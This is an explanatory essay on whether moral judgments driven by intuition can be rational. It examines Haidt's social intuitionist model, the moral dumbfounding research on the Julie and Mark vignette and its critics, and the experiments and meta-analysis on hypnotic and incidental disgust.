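# Can a moral judgment driven by intuition be rational?

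## Haidt's challenge and what it would take to answer it

A moral judgment is an evaluation of an act or a person as morally good, bad, right or wrong. When asked, people can usually give reasons for their judgments. Psychologists study how these judgments arise, while philosophers ask whether people have good grounds for them. But one psychological theory of how moral judgments arise can seem to show that most of them have no good grounds.

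According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg dominated research on moral judgment in the 1970s and 1980s. He gave people dilemmas and asked them to explain their answers. In the best known, a man named Heinz must decide whether to break into a druggist's shop and steal a drug that may save his dying wife. Kohlberg assumed that people reach a verdict by reasoning, and he studied how that reasoning matures. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist then at the University of Virginia, attacked this assumption in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He argued that quick intuitions cause most moral judgments and that the reasons come afterwards. In his title, judgment is the dog and reasoning is the tail, and people wrongly believe that the tail wags the dog.

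### Judgment, intuition and reasoning

Haidt defines moral judgments as evaluations of a person's actions or character against virtues that a culture or subculture holds obligatory. "She is a daring chef" is therefore not a moral judgment, since nobody has a duty to cook daringly. Haidt deliberately leaves a wide range of marginal cases, such as when people in some health-conscious circles look down morally on those who eat cheeseburgers.

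Haidt defines a moral intuition as the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment, together with a feeling of good or bad, liking or disliking. The person is not aware of having searched for evidence, weighed it or drawn a conclusion. Moral reasoning is conscious mental activity that works on information about people to reach a moral judgment. Some of its steps may be unconscious, but the person is aware of at least a few, and the activity takes effort and is under the person's control.

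Haidt distinguishes intuition from reasoning by awareness, and he insists that this is not the contrast between emotion and thought. An inference that happens entirely outside awareness is not reasoning in his sense, however intelligent it may be. But he counts intuition as a kind of cognition, so tracing a judgment to intuition does not by itself show that it came from blind feeling.

### The six links

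Haidt's social intuitionist model consists of six links, or processes, that connect one person's intuitions, judgments and reasoning with those of another. In one of his examples, a friend tells you how a man called Robert mistreated her.

1. The intuitive judgment link. Your friend's condemnation of Robert appears in her mind at once and without effort, as the result of an intuition.
2. The post hoc reasoning link. With the verdict already in place, she searches for arguments that support it.
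3. The reasoned persuasion link. She puts those arguments to you. Haidt conjectures that when this works, it works by triggering a new intuition in you, and seldom by the force of logic.
4. The social persuasion link. The bare fact that your friend condemns Robert pulls your own judgment towards hers, even if she offers no argument.
5. The reasoned judgment link. You reason your way to a verdict that overrides your first intuition. Haidt expects this to be rare, and to happen mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has mental capacity to spare. Against a strong intuition, the reasoned verdict may govern what the person says while the old verdict lives on underneath.
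6. The private reflection link. As you think the case over, a new intuition arises that contradicts the first, most often because you have put yourself in somebody else's place. Abortion may feel wrong to a person who is thinking of the fetus and right when the same person thinks of the woman. You then follow the stronger intuition, or choose between them by a rule.

The first four links form the core of the model, and the older rationalist theories concentrate on the last two. Haidt thinks reasoning has real influence on judgments through three of the links (3, 5 and 6), but that most of this influence passes between people rather than occurring within one person. His example of reasoned persuasion at its best is Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which he says got white Americans to see segregation as unjust more through metaphor and image than through logical argument.

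### Four reasons to doubt that reasoning causes judgment

Haidt begins with the speed of evaluation. In experiments, a pleasant or unpleasant word or face affects, within a quarter of a second, how people respond to the next thing they see. Observers who watch five seconds of somebody's behaviour form nearly the same impression as observers who watch for much longer. Most of this research concerns liking and disliking in general. It establishes that a fast evaluative process exists and is always running, but only that this process might cause moral verdicts.

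His next reason is that when people do reason, their reasoning is often motivated, like a lawyer's defence of a client. When people expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose views they knew, they shifted their own stated attitudes towards the partner's beforehand. When students with strong opinions about the death penalty read research on both sides, they accepted the studies that supported their view and found fault with the others. Haidt grants that reasoning can be objective when a person has time, wants to be accurate and has no prior verdict or relationship to protect. He thinks those conditions are rare in gossip and quarrels, where most moral judgment takes place.

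The evidence on post hoc reasoning, in which people come up with reasons after a judgment and present them as its cause, poses a more serious challenge. Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter asked people to take electric shocks. Some first swallowed a dummy pill that they were told would produce the same symptoms as a shock. These people took four times as much current, apparently because they attributed their palpitations to the pill. Only a quarter of them reported making this connection. The rest gave other explanations, and one thought that building radios as a boy might have got him used to shocks. Haidt extends the point to moral judgment. A young child who says that an act is wrong "because she'll get punished" will also say that hitting is wrong when nobody punishes it, so the reason the child gives cannot be what produced the judgment. Adults who condemn a harmless act of incest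 and then find that they cannot say why, a reaction Haidt calls moral dumbfounding, seem to be in the same position, except that they have run out of reasons to give.

If Haidt is right, people's explanations of their moral judgments are poor evidence of what produced those judgments. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) sorted the explanations participants wrote for their judgments after seeing other people's views. About 60 per cent appealed to moral conviction, 37 per cent to context or procedure and 22 per cent to harm. Kohlberg would have taken such figures as evidence of how people reason, whereas Haidt would take them as evidence of what the participants' community accepts as a good reason.

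The last of the four reasons concerns action. Psychopaths are often intelligent, know the rules and understand what their acts do to others, but they do not care. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keep their knowledge of moral rules but lose much of their emotional response and make very bad decisions in real life. This is the weakest support for Haidt's thesis, because the thesis is about judgment rather than action. Haidt reports that these brain-damaged patients respond normally to hypothetical moral dilemmas, which suggests, if anything, that people can still make sound moral judgments after losing much of their emotional response. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, examined one such argument and concluded that the evidence on psychopaths is perfectly compatible with rationalist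 accounts.

Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative, not as an established fact. The field has since settled between his view and Kohlberg's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dominant view as a hybrid, on which many everyday judgments come in flashes, while new or difficult cases, and sometimes explicit counterarguments, can lead people to reason towards new verdicts. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people who thought about the reasons for their choices in moral dilemmas became more sensitive to moral norms, though no more sensitive to consequences. This finding supports the rationalist side, because it shows that private reasoning does change some verdicts. But the hybrid view still leaves a very large number of judgments to intuition, so the question of whether those judgments can be rational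 still arises.

### From a description to a challenge

Haidt stresses at the outset that his claim is descriptive. It concerns how people in fact judge, and he denies that it says anything about how they ought to judge. Nor does he recommend trusting one's gut. He cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron on the bad and even disastrous results of moral intuitions in public policy, public health and the law of damages. A conclusion about rationality therefore needs something more than the model. With the missing piece added, the argument runs:

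1. Intuition, and not reasoning, causes most moral judgments.
2. A moral judgment is rational only if reasoning caused it.
3. Therefore most moral judgments are not rational.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Haidt asserts only the first. He would probably reject premise 2, since he writes that his review does not imply that people are irrational, and that rationality is rooted in perception, intuition and other quick operations that are "generally quite accurate".

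The second premise has some appeal. If a magistrate convicts on a hunch and works out the grounds afterwards, the defendant has a complaint even if the grounds are excellent, because those grounds played no part in the decision. Premise 2 extends that complaint to everyone who judges first and argues later.

No experiment could show that premise 2 is true. Suppose a laboratory could observe every mental process in a thousand people as they made moral judgments, and found that in 950 of them no conscious step came before the verdict. That would be strong evidence for premise 1, but someone who thinks an unconscious process can be rational could accept the result and still reject premise 2. People do many simple sums unconsciously, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and nobody calls the answers irrational for that reason. A defender of premise 2 might reply that morality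 is special, perhaps because a moral verdict can seriously harm another person, who may demand a justification. That may be so, but it is a claim about what people owe one another, so it needs a philosophical argument.

A survey would not help either. It could show whether most people withhold the word "rational" from snap judgments, but Kauppinen (2014), in *Ethics and Empirical Psychology*, gives reasons to treat such answers as weak evidence even about what a word means. People misapply their own concepts in hard cases, and they speak loosely, as when somebody cries "I knew it!" after a lucky guess. Kauppinen also describes a traditional division of labour in which psychology can find out whether a fetus feels anything but cannot supply the principle that creatures which feel pleasure and pain deserve moral consideration. The argument above divides in the same way, since premise 1 is a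 psychological finding and premise 2 is a principle that psychology cannot supply.

In a later paper, Haidt and Fredrik Björklund went beyond psychology and concluded that moral facts hold only relative to a community, not for every rational creature. The blog post *Psychologists Mangle Philosophy* (2008) calls their psychology unsurprising but objects that their philosophical conclusion grossly overreaches.

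The argument also needs "reasoning" to mean the same thing in both premises. The philosopher Joshua May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, thinks Haidt's definition is too narrow, because people also draw inferences quickly and without awareness. For example, a parent may suddenly conclude that her son is on drugs without noticing that the conclusion rests on other things she believes. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons (2007), in *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment*, likewise hold that moral principles can operate automatically, so the reasons people give afterwards need not be inventions. If "reasoning" includes processes like these, premise 2 becomes much easier to believe, but Haidt's evidence no longer supports premise 1, since it mostly shows the absence of conscious steps. Haidt's narrower definition leaves premise 1 well supported, but then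 premise 2 looks doubtful.

### Which rationalism is at stake

Moral rationalism is, broadly, the view that moral judgment rests on reason, but philosophers have used the name for several claims. *The many moral rationalisms* (2018), a collection edited by Karen Jones and François Schroeter, separates four of them. The psychological thesis is that reason is the source of moral judgment. The metaphysical thesis is that moral requirements consist in the conclusions of practical reason, the kind that guides action. The epistemological thesis is that people can know moral requirements a priori, that is, without evidence from experience. The normative thesis is that a moral requirement always gives a valid reason for action.

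Haidt's evidence bears on the psychological thesis, in the form that claims reasoning produces people's judgments. The other theses could be true even if that one is false. Michael Smith, in *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, allows that a person may first have accepted a moral belief on somebody else's say-so. On the rationalist view, the belief becomes a priori knowledge through the support it gets later, when the person tests judgments about cases and general principles against each other. How someone acquired a belief is therefore a separate matter from how they can come to know it. Experiments bear even less on the normative thesis. In Smith's example, a man on his way to a play meets someone struggling with parcels. He has a moral reason to help, whether or not he wants to, and even if his reason to catch his train turns out to weigh as much. No discovery about what goes on in his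 mind when he sees the parcels could remove that reason.

### Rational in what sense?

"Rational" is ambiguous too. In a discussion of Haidt's model, the philosopher Christian Miller distinguishes subjective from objective rationality. A judgment is subjectively rational if it responds properly, consciously or not, to what are reasons by the person's own lights. A traveller who trusts last year's timetable and hurries to the station for a train that no longer runs is rational in this sense. A judgment is objectively rational if it responds properly to the reasons that actually exist. A cook might pour away a pot of soup because the smell puts him off, although he is sure the smell means nothing and thinks he is being silly. If the soup has in fact gone bad and that is what he smells, he is responding to a good reason to throw it away, even though he has no reason to by his own lights.

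Miller thinks that Haidt's model threatens only subjective rationality. It would be startling if people did not base their verdicts on what they themselves take to be reasons, but those verdicts might still match the reasons that really bear on the case. And since Miller allows that people can respond to their own reasons unconsciously, even subjective rationality does not require reasoning in Haidt's sense.

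A related dispute concerns justification, or what gives a person the right to hold a belief. Internalists say that only something the believer can become aware of by reflection can justify it. A woman believes that the pharmacy closes at six because she remembers reading the sign on the door, and when her husband doubts it she can say so. Externalists say that facts which the believer cannot access may do the job, and the best-known version, reliabilism, looks to whether the belief came from a process that usually yields true ones. A man recognises his sister's voice on a bad telephone line. He is almost never wrong about this and has no idea what in the sound gives her away. For an externalist his record is enough, even if he has never given it a thought. (Philosophers also use both words for a different quarrel, over whether moral judgments must motivate the people who make them.)

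Premise 2 is more plausible under internalism, because people by definition cannot observe how their intuitions arise. But even an internalist need not accept it. Someone who sees a red cup on the table has an accessible ground for believing the cup is there, namely how things look, without having reasoned at all.

There are three main ways to reject premise 2 and still explain what makes an intuitive judgment rational. The first is to say that the intuition tracks the moral reasons, meaning it reliably matches them, whatever the mechanism and whether or not the person knows it. The second is to say that the intuition is reasons-responsive, meaning it occurs because a reason is present and would change if the reason changed. The third is to say that the intuition is conditioned, meaning that something responsive to reasons shaped it in the past, such as the person's own thinking, learning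 from experience or the arguments of a community. This fits the suggestion in Fine (2006) that automatic judgments may reflect earlier moral reasoning.

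## Julie and Mark: condemning an act without being able to say why

All three answers require a rational intuition to have a reason somewhere behind it. In Haidt's most famous example, there seems to be no such reason. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, are travelling through France on their summer break from college. One night, alone in a cabin by the beach, they decide that having sex would be interesting and fun. Julie already takes the pill, and Mark also uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and keeping the secret brings them closer together. Haidt asked people whether what they did was OK.

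Haidt reports that most people immediately say it was wrong for the siblings to have sex, and then look for a reason. They bring up inbreeding but remember that the siblings used contraception. They predict emotional damage, although the story ends happily. Many eventually give up and say that they cannot explain it but "just know it's wrong". This is called moral dumbfounding. Haidt thinks people judge the act by an immediate feeling of revulsion, so they keep their verdict even after every argument for it fails.

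People who really had no reason for their verdict would fail even the test of subjective rationality, because the verdict would not be based on anything they themselves consider a reason. But an interviewer observes only that they state no reason, and much of the later research on dumbfounding is about whether they have one.

### The interviews of 2000

*Moral dumbfounding* (Björklund, Haidt and Murphy, 2000) reports on interviews with about thirty undergraduates at the University of Virginia. Lund University in Sweden issued the report, which was never published in a peer-reviewed journal. The anthropologists Astuti and Bloch (2015) describe the five tasks in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*. Students judged three stories: Heinz's theft of the drug, Julie and Mark's night in the cabin, and a woman who cooks and eats a piece of a human corpse from the laboratory where she works. In the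 other two tasks, the experimenter asked them to drink from a glass of juice that a sterilised cockroach had been dipped into, and to sign away their souls after death.

The design depends on comparing these tasks. Heinz's theft harms the druggist and may save a life, so students should have plenty to say about it. The researchers wrote the stories about the siblings and the corpse to involve no harm. The juice and soul tasks were also repellent and harmless, but they raised no moral question. Throughout, the experimenter argued against whatever reasons the students gave.

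The researchers looked for several signs of dumbfounding. Students might drop an argument, admit that they had no reason, or fall back on an "unsupported declaration" such as "It's just wrong to do that!" Some fidgeted, laughed nervously or looked doubtful. According to the course notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, students made the fewest unsupported declarations about Heinz and significantly more about the siblings. But McHugh (2018) points out in *“It’s wrong but I can’t explain why!” Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement* that the researchers never reported which responses made a student count as dumbfounded, or how many students did. At the start, 20 per cent of the students said that the siblings' act was OK, and by the end 32 per cent did. Critics have had to work from the remaining 68 per cent, a rougher figure that includes everyone who still condemned the siblings, with or without a reason.

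### Offences without victims

Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias had found signs of the same reaction in a 1993 study. They asked people of different ages and social classes in Brazil and the United States about acts such as eating the family dog after a car has killed it, cleaning the toilet with the national flag, and masturbating with a chicken carcass before eating it. By Haidt's account, most participants agreed that these acts hurt nobody but still usually called them universally wrong. Whether watching an act would bother participants predicted their verdict better than whether they thought it was harmful.

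This counts against the idea that people condemn only what they think is harmful, but it does not show that they condemn for no reason, because there are reasons besides harm. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) point out in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that students at the University of Pennsylvania and other well-off Philadelphians mostly let the acts pass if they saw no harm to others. Poorer participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them, and Haidt himself attributed this to their broader idea of morality, which includes respect for authority and tradition. Someone who thinks a flag deserves respect has a reason to object when a neighbour scrubs the toilet with it, and would presumably also hate to watch. When Royzman and colleagues gave the flag story to 26 Pennsylvania students, only 27 per cent called the act morally wrong, and those who did appealed to what the flag stands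 for.

### What the participants believed

Herbert Saltzstein and Tziporah Kasachkoff objected in 2004 that people who cannot produce a reason when asked may still have one. To find out, a researcher has to know what they believe. Royzman and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which Bernie offers his officemate Cassie a can of tuna, and she declines it because it has no dolphin-free label. He explains that it is skipjack, a fish that dolphins do not swim with, and she still declines. Cassie is being unreasonable if dolphins were her only concern and she believes Bernie. But if she doubts his research, or has a rule against taking gifts from officemates, his argument does not address her reason for declining.

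Haidt's interviewer answered every worry about emotional damage by pointing to the story. Royzman and colleagues tested whether people believed the story by having 24 undergraduates rate four of its assurances from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students accepted that the siblings would keep the secret (average rating 83) but doubted that they would never do it again (37). They mostly rejected the claims that the relationship would not suffer (25) and that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

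A second experiment recreated the interview. Of 28 students, 21 condemned the siblings. These 21 could choose reasons from a list of possible harms and add their own. Almost all then heard a devil's advocate, who ended by stating as a given that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of those who heard this changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons chosen from the list fell from about two to 0.3. At some point, 15 of the 21 picked the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt that the act was wrong, so an interviewer using Haidt's signs would have called them dumbfounded.

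The interviewer then asked the students two questions about what they believed. All 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences, and 19 could not believe it would leave the relationship unharmed. When the interviewer pointed out to 17 of them that these answers conflicted with withdrawing their reasons, all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn them. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had taken the speech as an instruction to answer as if no harm were possible.

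This is strong evidence against taking the original interviews at face value. The interviewer had ruled out harm as a reason, and the students politely went along. They even gave up reasons that the speech did not contradict. Ten students had appealed to rules, saying for example that incest is inherently immoral, and seven of them later said they had no strong reason.

Royzman and colleagues then tried to count the people who truly had no reason for their verdict. They surveyed 53 students over a semester. The students gave their verdict on Julie and Mark, and four weeks later they said whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it harms nobody, and whether they believed the story's assurances that the siblings had done no harm. Only 14 believed the assurances and thought that harmless violations are acceptable. Ten of them had not condemned the siblings in the first place. The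 researchers interviewed the other four. One withdrew her verdict, another gave up the view that harmless violations are acceptable, and a third explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth saw the contradiction but kept his verdict. Royzman and colleagues therefore counted one dumbfounded person among the 53.

That estimate is probably too low. About a third of the 53 had said that the siblings' act was OK, so they had no condemnation to defend. The count also treats agreement that breaking a moral norm for fun is inherently wrong as a reason, but some students may only have been restating their unexplained verdict in more general words. When asked for a further reason, however, about seven in ten of those who took this view cited bad consequences for people at large, though this was a month after they gave their verdict.

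An appeal to people at large resembles what Astuti and Bloch heard during their fieldwork in Madagascar. People there call incest *loza*, a calamity, and say it makes crops fail and children die even if the couple did not know they were related. Asked why incest should do this, they too cannot explain. Astuti and Bloch think their informants take a question about two individuals as a larger one about what would be left of kinship, and of social rules in general, if brothers and sisters could have sex. They suggest that Haidt's students were thinking similarly. This is a conjecture, since they interviewed none of those students. But it is a possible reason that does not depend on Julie and Mark's contraception or later happiness, so the devil's advocate could not have rebutted it by pointing to either.

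### How common is dumbfounding?

Other researchers have found more dumbfounding than one case in 53. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), McHugh, McGann and colleagues found rates of 20 and 16 per cent in two computer-based studies, or 32 and 24 per cent when they also counted unsupported declarations. The same group then questioned whether people who tick a reason on a researcher's list had that reason all along. In *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), they looked for participants who stated a harm-based reason, endorsed it and applied it consistently in other contexts. They found few such participants, and they still found dumbfounding. They put the rate of false exclusions at 50 per cent under Royzman's criteria and less than 10 per cent under their own.

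However, people can have a reason for a judgment without applying it consistently. A woman may refuse to lend money to her brother because he never pays it back, and then lend some to a friend who never does either. The brother's record was still her reason for refusing him. The stricter criteria help avoid crediting people with reasons they only took from the questionnaire, but they also miss some reasons that people hold and apply inconsistently.

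In *Just wrong?* (2023), McHugh, Zhang and colleagues ran the test outside the West. Participants judged a story, read three counterarguments, and then read a statement defending the act. They could reply that there was nothing wrong with the act, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they could not think of a reason. Only the last reply counted as dumbfounded. In the sample drawn mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, the researchers replaced the stories about the siblings and the cannibal with less offensive ones. The table gives the percentage of dumbfounded replies to each story.

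| Sample | Heinz | Man pushed off a bridge | Siblings | Cannibalism | Broken promise to a dying mother | Eating the family dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 Chinese students | 19 | 21 | 17 | 31 | – | – |
| 181 Indians | 11 | 26 | 18 | 24 | – | – |
| 253 people, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa | 12 | 19 | – | – | 9 | 16 |

About half of the Chinese students and half of the Indian participants gave a dumbfounded reply at least once. The Indian participants were most often dumbfounded by a story in which somebody pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five other people. The man's death is an obvious reason to condemn the push, yet 47 of the 181 said that it was wrong and that they could not think of a reason. Perhaps they wanted a reason strong enough to outweigh five lives, or perhaps they were tired of the questions. A dumbfounded reply is therefore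 poor evidence that there is no reason to condemn an act.

Putting a reason into words also takes effort that reaching the verdict does not seem to need. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) reports a preregistered study of 1,686 people that tested cognitive load, meaning extra demands on a person's attention. Load made people less likely to give reasons and more likely to be dumbfounded, but it left their verdicts unchanged. Haidt and Björklund had described the same pattern in an experiment they never wrote up in full. Haidt's model predicts this pattern, but one would expect it equally if a reason can produce a verdict without being put into words.

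People may also lack practice in explaining why such an act is wrong. According to *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, people learn that a taboo act is wrong without ever hearing anyone discuss it. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject, without debate, a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. Someone who grows up among people who don't discuss incest will know few arguments about it, even if good ones exist.

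### The risk that Julie and Mark took

The philosopher Peter Railton, in *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), offers a reason that the story does not rule out. On his reading, the siblings took a reckless risk, and people sense this without being able to name it. Julie and Mark could not have known that the night would end well. They might have damaged a relationship they would need for the rest of their lives, and all they stood to gain was an interesting evening. Railton holds that experience trains people's feelings to detect such dangers.

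The happy ending does not answer this objection, because a risk depends on what could have happened. Suppose two brothers row across a shipping lane in thick fog for a bet and arrive safe and happy. Anyone who thinks this was irresponsible will still think so after learning that no ship came. The devil's advocate could reply only by showing that the brothers knew the lane was empty, and nothing in Haidt's story indicates that Julie and Mark knew beforehand that they would come to no harm.

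Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) tested a similar idea in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*. Their analogy was drunk driving, which people condemn even when the driver gets home safely. In their first experiment, 238 people read about the cannibal and about Julie and Mark, who were changed to first cousins so that the ratings would vary more. The more likely people thought it was that the act could have done harm, the more severely they condemned it. The correlation was 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the cannibal. For four further stories, two of them about adult siblings, the correlations were between 0.54 and 0.63.

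Haidt would probably reply that the risk is itself a post hoc reason. He has made this reply before, to Elliot Turiel and his colleagues, who had found that people who condemn abortion, pornography or incest also tend to mention harmful consequences. They concluded that beliefs about the facts shape the verdicts. Haidt answered that the verdict could just as well shape the belief. For example, a gut feeling against abortion might lead a person to think that life begins at conception. Revulsion at incest might likewise make incest look dangerous.

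Some of Stanley and colleagues' figures fit this reply well. In one story, a man alone in a secluded forest has sex with a dead coyote while wearing a condom. Participants rated the likelihood of harm at 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, and it is hard to see what danger they had in mind. In five of the six stories where the researchers also measured disgust, it was more closely associated with condemnation than perceived risk was. Royzman and colleagues accept evidence that people quickly infer harm wherever they see a wrong. They add that such a belief is still sincere, and that someone who holds it still has a reason from their own point of view.

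In an experiment with 636 people, Stanley and colleagues tested whether thoughts of risk can affect the verdict. Each participant read one of the two original stories. Half then read three ways the act could have done harm. For the cousins, the contraception could have failed, the relationship could have suffered, or friends and family could have found out. The others read three neutral alternatives, such as that the trip could have been to Switzerland. On a scale from 1 to 7, thinking about possible harms raised the average condemnation of the cousins from 4.57 to 5.04 and of the cannibal from 6.11 to 6.46.

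Participants were randomly assigned to read about the harms or not, so a prior verdict cannot explain the difference. But people who had read only about topics such as Switzerland condemned the acts almost as severely. The experiment shows that people's verdicts can respond to a risk once somebody has mentioned it. Haidt can accept that, because in his model one person's words often trigger a new intuition in another. Railton's view requires that people were already responding to the risk before anybody mentioned it.

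A better test would remove the risk by telling some participants that the siblings had known for certain beforehand that nothing could go wrong. If Railton is right, participants who believed this should condemn the siblings less, whereas Haidt would expect little change. The semester-long survey by Royzman and colleagues comes closest to such a test. Four of the 14 students who saw no harm and thought harmless violations acceptable had condemned the siblings, compared with about 32 of the other 39. Railton would predict this pattern, but the students reported their beliefs after their verdicts, so Haidt can again say that the verdicts came first.

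### Stating a reason, having one and being moved by it

Someone who says "it's just wrong" hasn't stated a reason, but he may still have one if he believes something that, by his own standards, counts against the act. The students who could not believe that the siblings would escape unharmed had such a reason, even though they said they had no strong one. So people's failure to give a reason doesn't show that they had none, and most people who condemn Julie and Mark probably do have one.

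But having a good reason to condemn Julie and Mark does not make a student's verdict rational, because the reason may play no part in it. She may sincerely expect incest to wreck a family, yet condemn them out of revulsion alone. Her verdict responds to her reason only if the reason helps to produce or sustain it. On Railton's account it does, so the intuition is reasons-responsive, while on Haidt's her expectation of harm is a by-product of the verdict.

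Either way, these experiments do not refute Haidt's descriptive claim, since they do not show that the students reached their verdicts by conscious reasoning, and Railton does not suppose that they did. Premise 2, that a judgment is rational only if reasoning caused it, is harder to defend. If people condemned the siblings because they sensed a real danger, it would be odd to call them irrational merely because they could not describe the danger.

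Interviews alone cannot establish whether people who condemned the act sensed a danger they could not name or felt only disgust, because in either case they will say that they just know it is wrong. An experimenter could learn more by inducing disgust where there is no danger and seeing whether people still condemn the act.

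## Hypnotically induced disgust: judgments caused by something irrelevant

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, used hypnosis to make people feel disgust at an ordinary word, put the word into short stories, and asked how wrong the characters' actions were. The word carried no information about the actions, so if people judged them more harshly when the word appeared, the disgust was presumably responsible.

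### The experiment

Thalia Wheatley and Haidt screened large psychology classes for people who were easy to hypnotise, and 64 of them took part in the first experiment. The hypnotist told half of the groups, under hypnosis, that they would feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read the word "often", and told the other half the same about "take". The hypnotist also told them to forget the instruction until they received a cue. Wheatley and Haidt analysed only the 45 who did forget it, since the others might have guessed where their disgust came from.

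The participants then read six stories, supposedly for an unrelated study. The stories were about second cousins who have a sexual relationship, a man who eats his dead dog, a congressman who takes bribes, a lawyer who looks for clients in a hospital emergency room, a shoplifter, and a student who steals library books. Each story had two versions with the same meaning, one for each disgust word. In one, the congressman "will take bribes from" the tobacco lobby, and in the other he "is often bribed by" it. Everyone read three stories that contained their own disgust word and three that did not. They rated how wrong and how disgusting each act was by marking a line, and the researchers converted the marks to scores from 0 to 100.

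Afterwards, assistants brought in cookies and invited everyone to "take" some. Participants who had learned to feel disgust at "take" took 0.53 cookies on average, and the others took 1.16, so the suggestion seems to have worked.

In the second experiment, with 63 people in the analysis, Wheatley and Haidt replaced the story about the dead dog with one about a woman who litters, and added a story in which nobody does anything wrong. In the added story, Dan, a student council representative, schedules discussions about academic issues. Depending on the version, he "tries to take" or "often picks" topics that appeal to both professors and students. Wheatley and Haidt expected people to overrule their disgust when judging Dan.

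| | Disgust, without the word | Disgust, with the word | Wrongness, without the word | Wrongness, with the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six offences, first experiment | 43.1 | 68.0 | 64.7 | 73.9 |
| Six offences, second experiment | 50.7 | 60.0 | 69.6 | 73.4 |
| The congressman, second experiment | 51.9 | 63.2 | 78.9 | 83.9 |
| Dan, second experiment | 2.3 | 20.9 | 2.7 | 14.0 |

In the first experiment, the word raised the offences' average wrongness rating by about nine points. In the second, it raised the average by less than four points, a difference that was statistically significant on only one of the researchers' two tests. The word had no significant effect on answers to unrelated questions, such as how much people approved of indoor shopping malls, so it had not simply put them in a bad mood. Dan's wrongness rating rose by about eleven points, which was clearly significant.

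Some participants looked for something to hold against Dan. One wrote that "it just seems like he's up to something", and another saw him as a "popularity-seeking snob". Others gave up looking for a reason, as did many people who condemned Julie and Mark. One wrote, "I don't know [why it's wrong], it just is." The people who condemned the siblings can be defended on the grounds that they may have sensed a danger, but Dan's choice of topics poses none.

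### What is wrong with the verdict on Dan

Suppose a woman has learned under hypnosis to feel disgust at "often", and condemns Dan when she reads that he often picks topics with wide appeal. By anybody's standards, including her own, the word "often" is no reason to condemn him, so her verdict is neither objectively nor subjectively rational. It does not track the moral reasons either. She would have felt the same disgust if Dan had often visited his grandmother, and none if the sentence had used "take" instead of "often" to describe the same conduct. This also shows her intuition is not reasons-responsive, because it depends on the wording and not on anything Dan did. Her past cannot make the intuition rational either, because it comes from an instruction she received earlier in the session, about a word the experimenters chose arbitrarily.

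In her defence, she may have taken the sickening feeling as a warning. One participant described it in much this way, writing that something seemed to be telling them that there was a problem with the story. Trusting such feelings may be a sensible habit if they have usually been right before, but this particular feeling would still be a false alarm.

People have a good reason to condemn the congressman, however, and they gave him 79 points even when the story didn't contain their disgust word. Only the five points the word added are due to something irrelevant.

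### Disgust in other laboratories

If most moral intuitions were like the one about Dan, moral judgment as Haidt describes it would rarely be rational. Hypnosis is rare outside laboratories, but bad smells and dirty rooms are common. Psychologists call disgust incidental when it has nothing to do with the act being judged. In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues induced incidental disgust with a foul-smelling spray, a filthy desk, a memory of something disgusting and a film scene set in a revolting toilet. Each method made some moral judgments harsher, but three of the four did so only among people who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations.

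Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined the results of 50 such experiments, including 19 unpublished ones. For each experiment, they divided the difference in ratings between the disgusted participants and the others by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. The average effect was 0.11. By this estimate, incidental disgust explains about 0.3 per cent of the variation in people's moral judgments.

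Even this estimate may be too high, because journals prefer to publish experiments that find an effect. The average effect was 0.17 in the published experiments and 0.03 in the unpublished ones. The small published experiments also reported larger effects than one would expect if nobody had held back disappointing results. Landy and Goodwin used a standard correction that estimates how many such results are missing. It added ten hypothetical studies, which reduced the average effect to −0.01. Because that figure depends on guesses about unseen studies, the 0.03 average from real unpublished experiments is perhaps better evidence, and it is also close to zero.

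Landy and Goodwin also doubt that these experiments measured only disgust. Someone filling in a questionnaire at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter, and that annoyance could carry over to the people in the stories. They therefore treat 0.11 as an upper limit.

Dan's case has a little more support. In 13 experiments where people judged acts that were not moral offences, disgust had an average effect of 0.21. Again, the effect was larger in the published experiments than in the unpublished ones, where it was not significant. In the closest thing to a repeat of the hypnosis study, Bieke David and Bunmi Olatunji trained 61 people, without hypnosis, to feel disgust at the word "part". These people did not judge stories containing the word more harshly.

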